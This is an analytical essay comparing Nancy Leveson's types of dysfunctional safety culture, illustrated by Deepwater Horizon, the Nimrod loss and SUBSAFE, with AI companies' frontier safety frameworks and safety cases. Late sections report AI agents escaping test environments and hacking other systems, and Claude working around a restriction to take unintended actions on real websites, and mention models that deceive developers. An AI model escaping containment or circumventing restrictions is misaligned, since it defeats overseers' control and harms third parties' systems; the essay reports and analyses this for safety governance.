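# Leveson's dysfunctional safety cultures and the safety frameworks of AI companies

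## What did Leveson mean by a dysfunctional safety culture?

Nancy Leveson is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her field is system safety, the engineering discipline of finding and controlling hazards in a whole system, including its people and organisations. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss, such as death or serious damage. She has worked on aircraft, weapons, chemical plants, nuclear power and medical devices for more than four decades, and she helped to investigate several major accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. From this work, she drew up a short list of organisational cultures in which accidents happen despite safety work, sometimes a great deal of it.

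A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when they appear. Critics of AI governance have charged that these frameworks are mere paperwork. Safety engineers have long made the same complaint about older industries, and Leveson's types make it somewhat more precise by describing how an organisation can produce safety documents and stay unsafe. The types come from mines, aircraft and oil rigs, so applying them to AI companies requires justification.

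### Safety as a control problem

In testimony on offshore drilling that the MIT Energy Initiative published, Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, accidents happen when nothing enforces the limits within which a system behaves safely. Her example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose O-ring did not control the release of propellant gas. Engineers traditionally blamed accidents on component failures and assumed that a system would be safe if each part was reliable enough. Leveson thinks this misses accidents in which no part fails but the parts interact badly.

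A controller is anyone or anything that acts on a process to keep it within those limits, such as an automatic valve, a driller, a manager onshore or a government inspector. The controller acts, receives feedback about the result, and acts again. Each decision depends on a model of the process, which for a human controller is what that person believes about its state. Suppose an engineering manager believes that the cement in an oil well has sealed it, and so orders the crew to remove the heavy drilling mud that holds the gas down. The order is sensible given that belief, but if the cement has not sealed the well, gas comes up the pipe. Leveson calls the whole arrangement of people, rules and technical controls, with the feedback between them, the safety control structure.

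Safety therefore depends heavily on whether warnings reach the people who make decisions. In *Managing Safety and the Safety Culture*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) describes an airliner that crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 while taking off from the wrong runway. Construction had changed the taxi routes, and other crews had got lost in the week before the crash. Maintenance workers had also worried about an accident but did not know how to tell anyone who could do something about it.

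Managers can also mistake years without an accident for a drop in risk, and then cut the safety measures that were preventing accidents. Controls may weaken for years before anything goes wrong, so Leveson would judge risk by the current state of the controls. She distrusts the usual method of multiplying an accident's severity by its likelihood, because nobody knows the likelihood for a new or changing system.

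### Where the culture sits

Safety culture is the part of an organisation's shared values and assumptions that governs how it treats safety and risk. Leveson takes this model from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided culture into three levels. The surface level consists of documents and routines, such as hazard analyses and accident reports. The middle level consists of stated rules and policies. The deepest level consists of assumptions that people seldom state and may not know they hold. *Designing an Effective SMS* (Leveson, 2025), a tutorial on safety management systems, asks which of four things belong to a safety culture: guidelines for a fault analysis, the results of one, the company safety policy, or the belief that safety and productivity conflict. In Schein's scheme, only the belief is the culture itself, and the other three reflect it.

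The levels can contradict each other. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives a small example from NASA. Before the Columbia accident, management was saying that safety came first, but the agency implied that the schedule did by giving shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch needed to finish the International Space Station.

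Leveson warns that changing only the top two levels has little lasting effect. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2018), in *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"*, argues nearly the opposite. He defines culture as collective practice, "the way we do things around here", and argues that managers can directly change practices but not values, and that values change once practices do. Few drivers wore seat belts until governments made them compulsory and fined people, and now most drivers believe in them. Shell was worried by the death rate in a Korean shipyard that was building its vessels, so it insisted that the yard dismiss managers when workers died. Hopkins reports a dramatic improvement.

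Hopkins and Leveson disagree less than they seem to. Hopkins's examples all involve enforced penalties. Leveson holds that culture change fails if the surrounding environment stays the same, and she tells managers to redesign incentives. Neither gives a reason to expect much from a new policy document that leaves pay, promotion and deadlines unchanged.

### The five types

Leveson's 2025 tutorial lists five "high accident" safety cultures.

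| Type | What people believe | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Accidents are inevitable, the price of productivity, and careless individuals cause them | Managers exhort everyone to be careful and make everyone responsible for safety |
| Denial | The risk is low | Managers dismiss warnings without investigation and hear only good news; analysts set out to show that the system is safe enough |
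| Compliance | Meeting the regulations will make the system safe enough | Staff write long safety arguments after the fact, with little effect on the product |
| Paperwork | Producing documents and analyses leads to safe products | A separate group writes most of the documents and has little to do with designers or operators |
| "Swagger" | Safety is for the timid | People take pride in running risks |

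*Engineering a Safer World* names only two of the five types, the culture of denial and the paperwork culture. In a paperwork culture, employees spend their time proving that the system is safe and little time making it safe. The book's example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Leveson had added compliance by the spring of 2016, when *Safety in Operations*, the lecture notes for her system safety course on MIT OpenCourseWare, listed three types, and by 2018 her list had all five.

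In 2012 and 2016, the belief that accidents are an unavoidable result of productive work was a symptom of denial. By 2018, it had become the core of a separate type, risk acceptance. The split makes sense because thinking no accident will happen and thinking accidents will always happen are opposite mistakes, even if both lead managers to do nothing.

The term "culture of denial" comes from Hopkins, as Leveson acknowledges. His best-known case is the Moura coal mine in Queensland, where an explosion killed 11 men in 1994. *Managing Major Hazards* (Hopkins, 2001) traces the explosion to organisational failure. *A culture of denial* (Hopkins, 2000) compares Moura with the Gretley mine, where water flooded in. The physical causes were unrelated, but at both mines a set of beliefs led managers to discount the possibility of disaster and dismiss the warning signs. *Counteracting the Cultural Causes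 of Disaster* gives the central belief as "it couldn't happen here". Hopkins also found a habit that Leveson's list leaves out. People at Moura trusted what they had seen for themselves and systematically discounted what others reported, so a warning could fail even if nobody wanted to suppress it.

Leveson answers people who call their industry inherently dangerous by pointing to other dangerous industries that have very few accidents. Airlines fly passengers in a metal tube at 30,000 feet, and navies keep crews underwater beside a nuclear reactor. The lecture notes also describe a subtler form of denial, in which a company says its accident rate is falling but has picked the statistic that gives the best result.

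The types overlap, and Leveson has placed safety cases under different ones. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Her drilling testimony puts safety cases under paperwork, while the 2016 notes and the 2025 tutorial put them under compliance. Denial also includes the habit of trying to show that a system is safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. So a long safety document alone does not place a company in any of the types. One also has to know why its staff wrote it and whether anyone changed a design or an operation because of it.

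### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean operated and BP leased. Eleven people died and 17 were injured. In her 2012 chapter, Leveson uses the rig as an example of broken feedback, drawing on press reports of a confidential survey of its workers. CBS News' *Gulf Rig Workers Had Big Safety Concerns* dates that survey to weeks before the explosion.

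Transocean had a system for tracking health and safety on the rig, called START (See, Think, Act, Reinforce, Track). Nearly all the workers whom the investigators interviewed thought it counterproductive, and many entered false data to get around it. One worker was terrified of losing the job for dropping something from a height, even though barriers closed off the area below and nobody could have been hurt. Workers felt able to raise concerns with managers on the rig, but expected reprisals if they took them to the division or head office. This distorted the company's picture of safety on the rig. In Leveson's terms, the managers onshore were controllers with a wrong model of the process, and the workers had good reasons for giving them false information.

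A review that Transocean commissioned months before the blowout was more favorable to the crew. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the reviewers called the rig's own safety culture robust. Almost everyone aboard felt free to speak up and expected action on problems the rig could fix itself. The reviewers also found a gap between the rig and the wider company. This broadly fits the survey, since feedback broke down between the rig and the shore.

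Besides the false entries, Transocean and BP had accurate information about the rig's problems. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) found that a five-person BP team had inspected the rig in September 2009, and that a Transocean team spent 14 days on it in April 2010, within two weeks of the disaster. Together, the inspections identified many deficiencies in equipment, safety systems and training. Yet on the day of the explosion, senior executives of both companies were aboard to congratulate the crew on its safety record. The rig had every certificate it needed, and in 2008 Transocean had won a safety award from the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling.

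The Chemical Safety Board found that both companies concentrated on personal safety, meaning injuries to individual workers, and gave less attention to the barriers that prevent a blowout. Leveson makes the same distinction in her testimony, between occupational safety and system safety. Days lost to injury are easy to count, so managers see that number improve and conclude that the plant is getting safer, when it may be getting more dangerous. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel that included Leveson had already told the company that it stressed personal safety at the expense of process safety, the oil industry's term for system safety.

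The blowout had more direct causes in the cementing and testing of the well, so honest entries in START might not have prevented it. But the case shows that several of Leveson's types can exist in one organisation. The executives' visit looks like denial, while the Chemical Safety Board describes a focus closer to minimal compliance with US regulations.

### Signs of a healthy culture

In a healthy culture, as Leveson describes it, people pass on bad news. Employees believe that managers want to hear their concerns and will act on them, and managers think their employees are worth listening to. People do what is necessary to reduce risk, whether or not regulations require it. Safety engineers work in the design team from the start, and when they assess a design, they look for evidence that it is unsafe. Everyone shares a concern for safety, but named people at every level, including the top,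 are responsible for particular parts of it.

Her favourite example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine every two or three years on average. It set up SUBSAFE after the loss of the Thresher that year, and Leveson wrote in a 2012 chapter that no submarine that met the programme's requirements had been lost since. Programme managers may choose only among options that an independent technical authority has found acceptable, and a third body checks compliance. SUBSAFE also demands documented evidence for everything it certifies. Since this is the organisation Leveson admires most, she can hardly mean that rules and records are themselves the fault.

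Alcoa, the aluminium company, is a weaker example. When Paul O'Neill became its chief executive, he announced that he would aim for zero injuries. Within a year profits hit a record, and Alcoa went on to become one of the safest companies in the world. Leveson takes this as evidence that safety and productivity support each other. But O'Neill's target was worker injuries, the same measure that she says misled managers in the oil industry, and one company's profits can rise for many reasons. Leveson, Dulac and Marais also write that safety goals often conflict with performance goals, and that deciding how much risk to accept is hard. Leveson's lecture notes add that the conflict disappears in the long term, which makes the two positions consistent but gives little help to managers who face the conflict in the short term.

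The tutorial presents the five types so that its audience can consider whether any resembles their own organisation, and the evidence behind them does not justify using them for much more. Leveson drew them from accident investigations, with no scoring method and no count of how many organisations with the same habits ran for decades without a disaster. Hopkins would go further and abandon the term "safety culture" as too confused to be useful. He accepts that people at Texas City had a culture of "casual compliance", following procedures when it suited them, because the phrase describes a set of behaviours that investigators still have to explain. He objects to investigators naming the culture as the root cause without examining the incentives, the supervision and the quality of the procedures.

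## How can safety documents make a system less safe?

Leveson's main example of a misused safety document is the safety case. Whoever writes one starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump, where the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The narrower claims cover three hazards: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. For each hazard, the writer has to show, with evidence such as test results, that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

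Britain adopted safety cases largely in response to disasters. In 1988 a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The HSE, Britain's safety regulator, traces the offshore safety case regulations of 1992 to the inquiry that followed. Under these rules a platform's operator has to argue that the platform is safe, and the regulator scrutinises the argument. In September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft too.

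### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Most of the wreckage had disappeared. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause. But British and American air safety investigators had both confirmed the main findings of the RAF's own inquiry.

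The danger had built up over decades. BAE's predecessors fitted one hot duct in about 1969 and another in about 1979, then installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. These changes left fuel close to heat in a bay with no fire suppression system. From the late 1990s the RAF also flew its ageing Nimrods harder, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

The safety case was the best chance to find the problem. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE did the first two phases and left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", including the risk of a fire at the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ, the defence company serving as independent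 adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team then went through the outstanding hazards and rated the duct fire "tolerable".

In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. In terms of Leveson's control model, the people who flew and repaired the aircraft had no feedback channel into the document used to decide which of the aircraft's risks were acceptable.

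Haddon-Cave blames much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the complacency predated the safety case. His central finding is that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. A useless one makes an aircraft more dangerous only if it changes what people do. Haddon-Cave thinks that it did, and that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. Once the ministry had officially examined and accepted the risk of a duct fire, for example, anyone who worried about it later had less reason to press the point.

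He lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them at great length, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring wear. Many consultants wrote only to comply with the rules and assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance, and the documents became "shelf-ware" that nobody consulted. Witnesses at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made a similar complaint, that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether a railway's safety case was any good.

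Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted the ministry to keep and shorten them, write them in-house with help from front-line crews, and rename them "risk cases". The government responded by creating a military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

### Leveson's objection

Leveson drew a harsher lesson from the Nimrod accident in a set of lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, where she says that the inquiry placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. This overstates the inquiry's findings. Haddon-Cave also blamed the design flaws, years of budget cuts and named individuals, and he thought that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft. However, Leveson's argument does not depend on the Nimrod.

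In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" to mean only an argument for why a system is safe. In her slides, she objects to asking for one because anybody can produce evidence that a system is safe, whether it is or not. Confirmation bias also tends to make people look for evidence that fits a conclusion they have already reached and interpret what they find in its favour. An engineer asked to show that an aircraft is safe will notice its 30 years of flying and pay less attention to its leaks.

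Writing the safety case after the design is finished can make this worse, because changes are by then expensive and the writer is under pressure to approve what exists. A separate safety group has even less influence over the design. In a 2013 message to a mailing list, Leveson complained that many of her colleagues thought the goal of safety engineering was to prove a design safe rather than to design safe systems. If engineers analyse the hazards while making design decisions, she wrote, they only have to package that work for the regulator. Thomas (2013), in *Measurement + Control*, agreed, but replied that regulators also need a structured explanation of why the package amounts to credible evidence. He was happy to call that explanation a safety case.

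Leveson's remedy is to give analysts the opposite task of finding ways the system could cause harm. They start with a hazard and work through the safety control structure, looking for ways that a missing, late or wrong command could bring it about. Her slides describe how analysts who were not advocates for a new missile defence system assessed it and found so many ways it could launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. Leveson is describing her own method, and nobody ran a safety case alongside it for comparison. But unlike the Nimrod safety case, the analysis changed what happened to the system it examined.

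Safety case researchers accept part of Leveson's criticism. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. The researchers who shaped the method in the 1990s told engineers to develop the case along with the design. But Hawkins's 2025 paper lists after-the-fact work among the weaknesses of current practice. A late safety case can still be useful. The Nimrod's came some 30 years after the aircraft entered service, and Haddon-Cave thought it could still have prevented the accident.

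Habli and colleagues do take confirmation bias seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Engineers dispute whether writing out an argument for safety makes the bias worse. Rae (2014), in *The Next Accident Awaits*, summarised a long debate on the same mailing list and named this as the point of scientific disagreement. Confirmation bias can also affect engineers who follow detailed rules.

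One proposed fix is to include defeaters in the safety case, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false that the case must then answer. Some defeaters count against the claim itself, such as a record of a failure that was claimed to be impossible. Others are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For the Nimrod, the burst of a hot duct on another aircraft in November 2004 would have counted directly against the "tolerable" rating. The heavier flying since the late 1990s would have weakened the appeal to 30 years of service, because the earlier years were a poor guide to the later ones.

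In Hawkins's method, the safety case's author stops after each layer of the argument to look for such challenges, and an independent reviewer examines the result. This brings safety cases much closer to what Leveson wants. But Hawkins illustrates the method only with the simplified insulin pump, so its effect on a real project is unknown. The quality of the defeaters also depends on who writes them. A team that already believes its aircraft is safe can list and answer a few weak doubts, which lengthens the document without seriously testing the argument.

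### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Leveson also says in her 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha and helped develop the safety case regime there, disputes this in a review with the same title as her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He points out that she gives no source and says that published North Sea data do not support her. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did, so they cannot show whether it reduced accidents. Wilkinson admits that the question is hard to settle because major accidents are rare and many other things affect them.

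He also thinks that Leveson relies too much on the Nimrod and should have quoted more from a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. Vectra found good support for the view that safety case regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. Views on whether it improved safety culture were mixed, though generally positive. Vectra reviewed *perceived* benefits, so its findings are weak evidence about accidents, but they suggest that writing a safety case can change how people think about a plant.

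Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is a strong regulator that challenges every safety case. That seems right, but appointing a reviewer doesn't guarantee a real challenge. Britain's railways had auditors, and the Nimrod had an independent adviser, who signed without reading the documents.

Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, as it is for most safety methods. They would ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. They also point out that the money for even a well-written safety case probably comes out of some other safety activity. If that activity would have prevented more accidents, the system ends up less safe, even though nobody has been misled.

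### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme is a useful test, because it demands a great deal of certification and Leveson admires it. Her *Engineering a Safer World* describes the accident that led to the programme. The Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, after a badly brazed pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During its last maintenance, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. The Navy let it sail even though 14 per cent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests there were more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine.

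SUBSAFE certifies only that the hull is watertight and that the critical systems for controlling and recovering from flooding will work. It accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or test. For a weld, this includes records of the procedure and the welder's qualification. If the evidence is missing, the Navy refuses certification, however good the work is. Estimates of the probability of an accident do not count, because usually nobody can verify them. The Nimrod's "tolerable" rating was a judgement that nobody could have checked the way an inspector checks a weld.

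The separation of powers also holds under pressure. Managers who complain that the requirements will stop them delivering a submarine must still meet those requirements and choose from independently approved designs. The Nimrod team, by contrast, rated the outstanding hazards itself while its parent organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 per cent.

SUBSAFE's audits are closer to peer review. A typical team has 20 to 30 people. About four-fifths of them come from other SUBSAFE facilities and take what they learn back to their own work. The teams aim to make the submarines safer and do not assess or blame individuals. In 1986 the programme's leaders concluded that they had become complacent and were auditing only individual ships. Since then auditors have also examined every level of the organisation, including headquarters, every two years.

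SUBSAFE auditors start by assuming that a facility complies with the requirements, and set out to confirm it. Leveson objects to much the same assumption in safety cases. It probably does less harm in SUBSAFE because the requirements are specific, so a missing record or a failed test plainly contradicts it. This suggests that vague claims contribute as much to bad safety cases as the wish to prove safety does.

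The Navy lost one submarine after SUBSAFE began, the Scorpion in May 1968, but it was not SUBSAFE certified. The Chief of Naval Operations had allowed a reduced overhaul and deferred the inspections to get it back to sea quickly. Leveson reports this herself, and her claim that no certified submarine has been lost is accurate as worded. But the loss of the Scorpion is also poor evidence that the programme works, because certification might not have prevented it. The most likely cause was the explosion of one of the submarine's own torpedoes, and SUBSAFE does not cover weapons safety.

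The Navy's record since 1963 is still impressive. It lost 15 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, but only three of them after 1944, so the rate had already fallen to about one every six years. At that rate, it would have lost seven or eight more by 2011, when Leveson's book went to press, but it lost only the Scorpion. SUBSAFE does not explain all of the improvement, because it covers only flooding and submarines changed in other ways too.

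Wilkinson doubts that the comparison helps the oil industry. He thinks the Navy can write detailed rules because it runs a few classes of similar submarines, whereas many companies run offshore platforms of very different designs. Leveson anticipates this kind of objection by pointing out that SUBSAFE involves 40,000 people, many of them private contractors at shipyards across the country. That shows the programme can work in a large organisation with commercial suppliers, but it doesn't address Wilkinson's point about the variety of the equipment.

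## Who has made this charge against AI companies, and are they right?

Most critics who call AI safety frameworks paperwork work in system safety or draw on it, and several cite Leveson. None of them bases the charge on her five types of dysfunctional safety culture. The chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI most directly, taking seven lessons from her book *Engineering a Safer World*. In the last lesson, on culture, Dobbe argues that people who look for someone to blame after an accident tend to stop asking how the whole system produced it. Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, recommends a "just culture" in which staff can report problems without fear. The chapter does not discuss denial or paperwork as types of culture.

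Other critics start from work further from Leveson's. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with established practice and borrows a phrase from the Nimrod Review. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Leveson's types, with a list of organisational failings drawn from past disasters. So the charge resembles Leveson's complaint about older industries, but it is not hers, and these critics contradict her on some points.

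### Testing the model or the system

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts surveyed the risks of general-purpose AI. The report defines a system as one or more AI models plus components such as a user interface or a content filter. This definition leaves out the user and the training, work instructions and bans that might prevent harm. In Dobbe's view, safety depends on how all of these interact, so nobody can establish it by examining the model.

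Developers can measure a model's reliability, meaning how consistently it produces the right outputs, but Dobbe, following Leveson, argues that reliability is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. A face recognition system can work perfectly and still help its owner persecute people. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but this is usually acceptable because pilots get fresh measurements and are trained for sudden changes. AI companies usually add filters or further training on human feedback to a finished model. These may make the model more reliable, but they aren't enough on their own to justify calling it safe. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and would often use simpler models for dangerous jobs.

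Some writers on AI safety cases look beyond the model. In *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask the developer to describe everything it will deploy, including the staff who review flagged outputs. The developer then lists the outcomes that must not happen and looks for ways that the parts could cause them, separately or together. But they expect developers to rely at first on an "inability argument", which is about the model alone. The argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. If that is true, Dobbe's objection doesn't apply, because the developer doesn't need to know which setting a model will be used in if it is harmless in all of them.

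This is also the main defence of judging models by their capabilities. Wilkinson's point about the variety of oil platforms applies even more strongly to a general-purpose model. An insulin pump has one use, whereas a company may release a chatbot to anyone with an account, for almost any purpose. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) think it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a system individually, and they call inability arguments a "useful starting point".

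Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who looks for software flaws in critical infrastructure. It picks the easiest damaging scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those will not help with harder ones. It then chooses test tasks that need the same skills, such as capture-the-flag hacking puzzles. Testers measure whether the model raises the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If it does not, the developer concludes that the model adds no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack.

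That is closer to hazard analysis than Dobbe's criticism suggests, since it starts from a harm and works back to what would have to happen first. But it depends on a lot of assumptions: that the list of scenarios includes the easiest ones, that the puzzles resemble real attacks, and that the testers get the model to perform as well as it can.

The inability argument also stops working once the model passes the tests. The developer then has to argue from safeguards, monitoring and user behaviour, which is the wider system Dobbe wanted to examine. Buhl and colleagues expected this and warned that the methods for such arguments were not yet well established. Dobbe's point has more force now than when he made it, because inability arguments in cybersecurity are already hard to sustain for the strongest models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that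 AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The lack of a single setting is also partly the companies' choice. Buhl and colleagues accept that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of general release, though they note that developers have a commercial interest in keeping the scope wide. A company that finds its model too general to analyse could release it for fewer uses.

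### Borrowed terms and missing numbers

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning adopting the terms of safety engineering but dropping its methods. In their account, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology, which sets a risk threshold above which somebody must act. Engineers then use a safety case to show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below that threshold. Google DeepMind's framework instead described using a safety case to help set the target for how robust a model's safeguards should be. Khlaaf and West object that this confuses setting the standard with showing that a system meets it.

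For a numerical example they use safety integrity levels (SILs), which engineers apply to protective equipment such as an emergency shutdown system.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

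Suppose the pressure in a chemical plant would reach an explosive level once a year without a shutdown system, and the regulator tolerates one explosion in 5,000 years. The system may then fail in at most one of 5,000 emergencies, or 0.02% of the time, which puts it in SIL 3. An engineer can compare that figure with test records for the valves and sensors. Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in the AI frameworks, where companies promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining the term.

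Goemans and colleagues deliberately left out a numerical threshold. They argue that nobody can yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI, and that tying the results of hacking puzzles to a probability of disaster would suggest rigour that does not exist. They call a qualitative threshold the most "intellectually honest" choice, though they admit it leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

Leveson distrusts such estimates and would probably take their side on this. Dobbe passes on the same lesson, that there may be better ways than probabilities to understand risk. An AI company that published a number would partly satisfy Khlaaf and West, but Leveson would want to know where it came from.

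Examples in the AI literature partly support her. Buhl and colleagues illustrate a threshold with a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues use a 0.1% chance, over the deployment period, of a catastrophe such as thousands of deaths. If the deployment lasts a year, the second threshold is ten thousand times as high as the first. Both are only illustrations, but a gap that large suggests that the numbers did not come from a shared method.

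Khlaaf and West make a better point about who should choose the threshold. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much to accept. Goemans and colleagues agree that how much risk to accept is a value judgement, and they assume somebody else has already made it. Under a voluntary framework, the company makes that judgement. This objection applies even if the threshold isn't a number. The shipyards can't relax SUBSAFE's requirements, even though those requirements aren't probabilities.

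Khlaaf and West's criticism, that AI companies create a "veneer of safety", is narrower than the critics' general charge. It concerns military and national security uses, where they worry that officials who see familiar terms will approve systems that don't meet military standards. They warn of this danger but do not show that it has happened.

Their argument about autonomy is weaker. They call it speculative to ascribe autonomy to AI models and think a safety framework should not include claims that nobody can verify. Kroll and colleagues similarly reject questions about risk "from AI" that draw attention away from specific systems. But in October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Although the incidents do not show that a model would plan a catastrophe,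 they show that a model can act outside its developer's intentions on other people's systems, which is a hazard engineers can analyse like any other.

The same incidents strengthen Khlaaf and West's complaint that companies do not define their terms when they promise that models will not "autonomously" try to "strategically undermine" safety measures. Without definitions, a company could say either that Claude undermined a safety measure when it worked around a restriction or that it did not.

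### Safety cases written at release

The Nimrod Review used "paper safety" to mean safety that exists in documents but not in the system. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases could inadvertently become paper safety. One of them, Ibrahim Habli, co-wrote the defence of safety cases against Leveson, so they object to AI researchers doing safety cases badly rather than to safety cases themselves.

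In most of the AI literature, they say, developers write the safety case once they have built the model and want to release it. The argument is then only that the developer looked for problems and found none. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one of many steps. For an AI model, the earlier decisions would include what dangerous material to remove from the training data and whether to build a design whose reasoning people cannot follow.

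Feakins and colleagues also question the reason for borrowing the method. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. If the AI version leaves out what engineers in those industries actually do, that experience is little evidence that it will work. This seems right, though the experience was never strong evidence, as Buhl and colleagues themselves acknowledge.

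One of their examples is the claim, in the cyberattack template, that a model poses no risk of *novel* attacks. Goemans and colleagues offer evidence for this claim but no argument connecting the two. The evidence is mainly plans to watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case and respond. Good plans might limit the damage, but they cannot show beforehand that the risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues admit that some of their claims could be false, and they include defeaters to show where the argument might fail.

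The criticism fits some authors better than others. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions. Buhl and colleagues also use deployment as their main example, but they tell developers to sketch the safety case during development, use it to choose safeguards, and update it when somebody finds a new way around those safeguards. Feakins and colleagues find this too brief. Their alternative covers development, release and later monitoring, but it is an illustrative diagram that they have not tried on a real model. It addresses two hazards: a model that deceives its developers, and one that helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

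Feakins and colleagues also disagree with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, whom they read as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest the reverse, because a company that understands its model poorly depends more on the people around it. Leveson's writing on control supports their view.

In a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Ryan Greenblatt raises an objection much like Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. He thinks that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. One reader replied that calling the document a risk report would do little to persuade staff to include extreme dangers they would otherwise leave out.

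Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt is criticising only the AI version. This addresses only part of his objection, because a team that starts early has time to change the model but can still want a particular answer. Clymer and colleagues propose that evaluators also review a "risk case", which would in effect put the AI system "on trial". This is close to Leveson's own remedy, but Feakins and colleagues are wary of risk cases because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

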